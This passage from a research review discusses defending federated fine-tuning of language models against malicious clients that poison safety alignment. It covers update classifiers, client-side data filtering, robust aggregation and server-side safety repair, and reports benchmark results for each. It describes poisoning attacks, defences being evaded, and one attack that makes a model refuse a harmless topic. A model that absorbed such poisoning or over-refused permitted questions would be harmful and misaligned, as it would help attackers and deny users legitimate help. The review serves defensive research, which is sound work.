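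The server multiplies each client's FedAvg weight by this new weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the new weights average less than 0.2, the server skips the round. The classifier deals with the majority problem by checking each update separately. With one honest and two malicious clients, a perfect detector would keep only the honest update. If all three were malicious, the server would keep the previous model.

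The next table compares MD-Judge scores when three clients in ten are malicious. The "No attack" column gives the scores for FedAvg with only honest clients.

| Model and data | No attack | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | Step-Level | Client-Level | Shadow-Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 20.58 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat and generated | 52.69 | 5.77 | 5.01 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
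| Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 59.04 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat and generated | 95.77 | 26.35 | 56.15 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

Shadow-Level came within 1.4 points of attack-free training in all four cases. It also remained effective when half the clients were malicious, scoring 75.38 compared with 7.69 for FedAvg with Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. The other two versions were less reliable. On Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, both did slightly worse than Multi-Krum. Helpfulness mostly stayed close to FedAvg's, but Step-Level reduced the MT-1 score from 3.95 to 3.02 on Llama 3.1 8B with WildChat and BeaverTails.

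On Llama 3.1 8B with 30% malicious clients, Shadow-Level flagged every malicious training step and no honest ones. Client-Level also caught every malicious update but wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 7.5% of the honest ones. The Client-Level percentages are consistent with a total of 60 updates, or 20 rounds of three clients, so they probably cover only the early part of training.

### What the detector needs

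The classifier can learn only from labelled attacks, so whoever runs the server needs a rough idea of what attacks to expect. Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on different examples from those in the main experiments, but both sets came from the same four datasets. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish BeaverTails and the generated data from ordinary chat logs, without learning what makes an update harmful. The researchers did not test whether it would catch harmful data from an unfamiliar source, or whether it would wrongly flag an honest hospital whose records look nothing like chat logs.

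They also published a plot in which honest and malicious updates form separate groups. The plot is weaker evidence than the detection rates, because the plotting method uses the labels to choose the view that best separates the groups.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector also has practical limits. Clients must start from the same random LoRA values that the server used when it trained the classifier, which may be hard to guarantee. A classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another, so the server would have to retrain it for each.

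Detection also becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, which Tao and colleagues call drift. They found that both Step-Level and Client-Level became less precise in later rounds, so they fixed each client's weight after round 20. These versions would therefore miss a client that began sending harmful updates later. Shadow-Level avoids most of the drift because its extra matrices do not depend on the changing shared model. However, its memory use rose from 20.62 to 41.24 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the consumer card that OpenFedLLM used.

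It is still unclear whether detection would work against an attacker who adapts to it, since Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghost in the Cloud* that a single participant can evade two other server-side defences.

### Why distance can fail where a classifier succeeds

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different tests. Ye and colleagues tested whether malicious updates stand out from the others when the server has no labelled examples, while Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier can recognise them after training on labelled examples.

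A simplified example shows how comparing distances between updates can miss malicious clients that a trained classifier can catch. Suppose each update has 100 numbers. The first 99 vary randomly between clients, with a standard deviation of 1, and the last is always 2 for a malicious client and −2 for an honest one. The squared distance averages 198 between two honest updates and 214 between an honest and a malicious one. These distances vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 28, which hides the 16-point gap. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to use only the last number, which separates the clients perfectly.

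Real updates contain millions of numbers, and much of the variation between honest clients comes from their different subjects and writing styles. Krum and cosine similarity count all of that variation, while Tao and colleagues' classifier learns which parts of it matter. They also trained it on early rounds, whereas Ye and colleagues drew their map at the end of training. The classifier's success undermines Ye and colleagues' broader claim that filtering out malicious clients by their models is "currently unsolvable". It does not prove that the classifier would have worked on the original Llama2-7B runs, because Tao and colleagues used other models.

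### Cleaning the data on clients' devices

FedDetox, by Zhu and colleagues, checks careless clients' data before training, which avoids the problem of reading updates. The server trains a classifier with 25 million parameters to imitate Llama Guard 3, a much larger safety model, and sends it to every client. When the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe, the client's software makes a standard refusal the preferred response and the original answer the dispreferred one, so that training on the example teaches the model to refuse.

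In a test of FedDetox on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, harmful training data raised the success rate of AdvBench attacks from 10.8% to 30.8%. FedDetox reduced it to 14.0%, while deleting the flagged examples reduced it only to 25.6%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was 45.8% after training on clean data and 33.9% after training on harmful data, and FedDetox raised it only to 38.9%. Like the filter in FedDQC, FedDetox runs on the client's own machine, so a malicious client can skip it.

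## Whether the finished model can be repaired

A server that repairs the model after training does not need to know which clients were malicious. Ye and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep training together, so that they still benefit from one another's private data, and to have the server add safety training before releasing the model. They call this a post-hoc defence.

### How uneven data defeats robust aggregation

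The case for repair is stronger when clients hold different kinds of data, because robust aggregation works poorly in that situation. Li and colleagues tested this in their Phi-3.5-Mini experiment. All 15 clients took part in every round, so the three malicious ones were never a majority. The 12 honest clients all held medical exam questions in one setup and mathematics problems in another. In a third, six held medical questions and six held mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer, which was 1.3% before training.

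| Combining rule | Medicine only | Mathematics only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. ClippedClustering shortens unusually long updates, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. ClippedClustering stopped the attack when all the honest clients worked in one field, but every rule failed when the honest clients came from two fields.

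In the mixed group, DnC may have discarded honest medical clients and kept malicious ones. That would explain why the model's medical accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.0% under DnC, while plain averaging raised it to 59.5%. A real group of organisations would probably look more like the mixed group than the uniform ones.

### How the repair works

The server takes the LoRA matrices from the last round of federated training and trains them for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples. The examples mix aligned data, which teaches safe responses, with normal data, which helps the model stay helpful. The 500 steps are half as many as the 1,000 consecutive steps the shared model went through during federated training (100 rounds of 10), though Ye and colleagues describe them as "a few training steps".

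They tried three sources for the examples:

- **An existing dataset.** The server samples both kinds of example from data that someone has already collected.
- **An outside model.** The server asks another language model, here Mistral-7B-Instruct, for questions that a malicious user might ask. It then sends each question back with a warning that the question is dangerous and a request for a safe response. It also asks for everyday questions and has the model answer them directly.
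- **The damaged model.** The server uses the same prompts on the model it is trying to repair.

A model that answers harmful requests can still write its own safety data, because malicious clients trained it to comply with plain requests and adding the warning can still prompt a safe response. The server then trains the model on the question and the safe response, leaving out the warning, so that it learns to respond safely without one.

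### What the repair achieved

Each cell in the next table gives the MD-Judge score followed by the MT-1 score. Three of the ten clients were malicious in every attacked run.

| Honest data | Attack data | Before repair | Existing dataset | Outside model | Damaged model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 25.96 / 4.14 | 44.23 / 4.11 | 84.23 / 4.23 | 72.88 / 3.73 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 11.35 / 4.19 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.69 / 3.89 |
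| WildChat | BeaverTails | 12.31 / 4.54 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 57.69 / 4.39 |
| WildChat | Generated | 5.78 / 4.40 | 13.27 / 4.61 | 72.50 / 4.13 | 62.12 / 4.33 |
| WildChat | None | 43.27 / 4.75 | 41.35 / 4.89 | 74.62 / 4.24 | 69.62 / 4.65 |

Data from the outside model worked best for safety. With WildChat and BeaverTails, it raised the MD-Judge score from 12.31 to 82.12, far above the 43.27 of a model trained without attackers. The existing dataset raised the score only to 17.50.

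The baseline of 43.27 is low, however, because the base model had no safety training and the honest clients supplied little. The same repair raised the unattacked model's score by 31 points, so much of the gain comes from ordinary safety training that the model had never received. It is therefore better to compare repaired models with and without an attack. After repair with the outside model's data, the attacked WildChat models scored 82.12 and 72.50, and the unattacked one scored 74.62, so the attack had no consistent effect on the score after repair.

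Self-repair did not fully undo the attacks. After training on its own safety data, the unattacked WildChat model scored 69.62, while the attacked ones scored 57.69 and 62.12. The gap in Rule scores was much wider, with 88.08 for the unattacked model and 51.54 and 58.08 for the attacked ones. The attacked models probably wrote worse safety data because they were already damaged.

The model seems to have learned more about chat than about safety from the existing dataset. Without an attack, training on it raised helpfulness slightly and lowered the MD-Judge score by about two points.

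Repair with the outside model's data held up in other settings:

- With one, two, three and four malicious clients in ten, the Rule scores after repair were 75.77, 74.23, 82.12 and 77.69. The score without attackers or repair was 79.04.
- With 50 clients, the MD-Judge score rose from 11.35 to 80.77, and with 100 it rose from 9.42 to 82.12.
- On Mistral-7B, the Rule score rose from 45.77 to 89.04, almost the 89.81 of attack-free training, while MT-1 slipped from 5.15 to 5.04.
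- When the server had used one of the six robust combining rules during training, the repaired model's MD-Judge score was between 82.31 and 88.08. It was 84.23 with FedAvg, so a server that plans to repair the model gains little from these rules.

In the programming experiment, the MD-Judge score rose from 7.50 to 25.77 after repair with the existing dataset and to 87.88 with the outside model. The model solved 24 of 164 coding problems (14.63%) before repair, 25 (15.24%) after repair with the existing dataset and 29 (17.68%) with the outside model. A model trained without the attack solved 28 (17.07%). These results show no sign that repair damaged the model's coding, but a test this small could not detect a slight loss. Ye and colleagues did not report self-repair in this experiment.

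### The cost in helpfulness

Some versions of the defence reduced helpfulness more than Ye and colleagues suggest when they write that it improves safety "without significant loss in helpfulness". Self-repair lowered MT-1 from 4.14 to 3.73 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. Repair with the outside model's data lowered it from 4.75 to 4.24 when there had been no attack.

Smaller changes may be due to chance. Tao and colleagues published duplicate attack-free runs for Llama 3.1 8B, in which the MT-1 scores differed by 0.18 in one pair and 0.01 in the other. A different model graded those answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a drop of 0.2 means little and a drop of 0.4 or 0.5 is probably real.

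Shorter training might reduce the loss in MT-1 score. When Ye and colleagues varied the length of self-repair from 100 to 500 steps, 400 steps gave the best MT-1 score in all four attacked settings. Even the least effective length raised the MD-Judge score for WildChat and BeaverTails to 41.73.

A server that cannot detect whether anyone attacked the model has to repair it every time, which makes the model less helpful even when all the clients were honest.

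### What the safety scores leave out

The paper's introduction mentions three safety benchmarks, but the experiments use only one, AdvBench, and measure responses to it in three ways. AdvBench's requests are blunt, much like the ones the server has the outside model write. In the careless-client experiment by Zhu and colleagues, questions disguised by a rewording program succeeded more than twice as often as plain AdvBench requests. Ye and colleagues did not test whether their repaired models resist reworded requests.

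The generated attack data and the repair data also use the same harmful questions, with different responses, whereas a real server would not know an attacker's questions. This overlap cannot explain the main result, because repair worked at least as well against BeaverTails, which has a separate set of questions.

A repaired model might also score well because it has become too ready to refuse. Ye and colleagues report no test of this. The MT-1 scores rule out a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses a harmless question because it mentions poison or weapons. The generated repair data might encourage this, since it was generated from prompts for either dangerous questions or everyday ones, with nothing in between.

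Two other papers show how easily such a fault could go unnoticed. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, malicious clients made a federated model refuse 95% of requests on one harmless topic, yet the model scored 4.20 on MT-1 and 92.5 on MD-Judge, close to the normal model's scores. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model that refused every harmful prompt after ordinary fine-tuning, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Neither model had gone through Ye and colleagues' repair. XSTest or a similar test would be an obvious addition to their experiments.

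### Repair of models that already had skills to lose

Li and colleagues judged repair less favourably. They tested it on the safety-trained chat models from their experiment in which the malicious clients left early. Three malicious clients had joined nine honest ones for about the first five of 11 rounds of medical training. The share of harmful answers reached 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. In the last four rounds, three clients with safety data replaced all the others, and both rates fell below 10%.

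According to the abstract, this repair "significantly sacrifices the model accuracy on the target task". The results in the body of the paper are milder. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, accuracy on the target task, medicine, fell by up to 3%. Accuracy on mathematics, which the clients were not training the model on, fell by 20%. Medical training would have reduced accuracy on mathematics anyway, but the decline became much steeper during the repair.

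The two groups agree that further training can restore safety. They disagree about its cost, and several differences between their experiments could explain why.

The most likely explanation is the difference in repair data. Li and colleagues used conversations about harmlessness, while Ye and colleagues mixed in ordinary questions and answers. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) notes that developers usually add general instructions to safety training to balance safety against usefulness. Li and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate, which could make a model forget more.

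The studies also used different tests. Li and colleagues used medical and mathematical questions with one correct answer. MT-1 rates general conversation and could miss a loss of specialist knowledge. Ye and colleagues' only specialist test was programming, at which their model was poor to begin with. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

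Both groups used LoRA for the repair, so it does not explain their disagreement. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA preserved most of a model's reasoning ability, whereas training all the parameters often causes a steep loss. In that work, the main model already had the reasoning ability, and LoRA added new matrices for safety. In Ye and colleagues' repair, by contrast, the server retrains the same matrices that store what the model learned from the clients. The server could instead freeze those matrices and train a new set for safety, but neither federated study tried this.

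### Later work on repair

Few studies have directly tested repair in federated learning. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* argues that with safety training at the server, the model may forget what it learned from clients, because the server lacks their data. It therefore relies on the few safety examples in each client's data instead. But the comparison supporting this choice included no malicious clients, and the study did not test safety training at the server. Tao and colleagues' main tests compare their detector with robust aggregation, not with repair.

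Researchers have done more work on repairing models that a company fine-tunes for individual customers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off between safety, usefulness and computation in earlier methods, and proposes a repair that uses a single safety example. *TRACE* (2026) measures how severe the trade-off can be when a company repairs every customer's model with the same strength. With an older method called RESTA, increasing the strength raised the safety rate of a maliciously trained model from 10.5% to 74.4%, but cut the task accuracy of a harmless customer's model from 50.4% to 6.3%. TRACE's own method reached 99.7% safety with accuracy still at 50.4%. The operator of a federated server has a similar problem, because they must choose how strongly to repair a model without knowing whether anyone attacked it. Nobody has yet shown that TRACE's method works on a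 model trained by many clients.

Even a perfect repair would protect only people who use the repaired version, because a malicious client can keep the damaged copy it received during training. If the group resumed training with the same members, it would also have to repeat the repair, because the attack by Li and colleagues took hold within five rounds.
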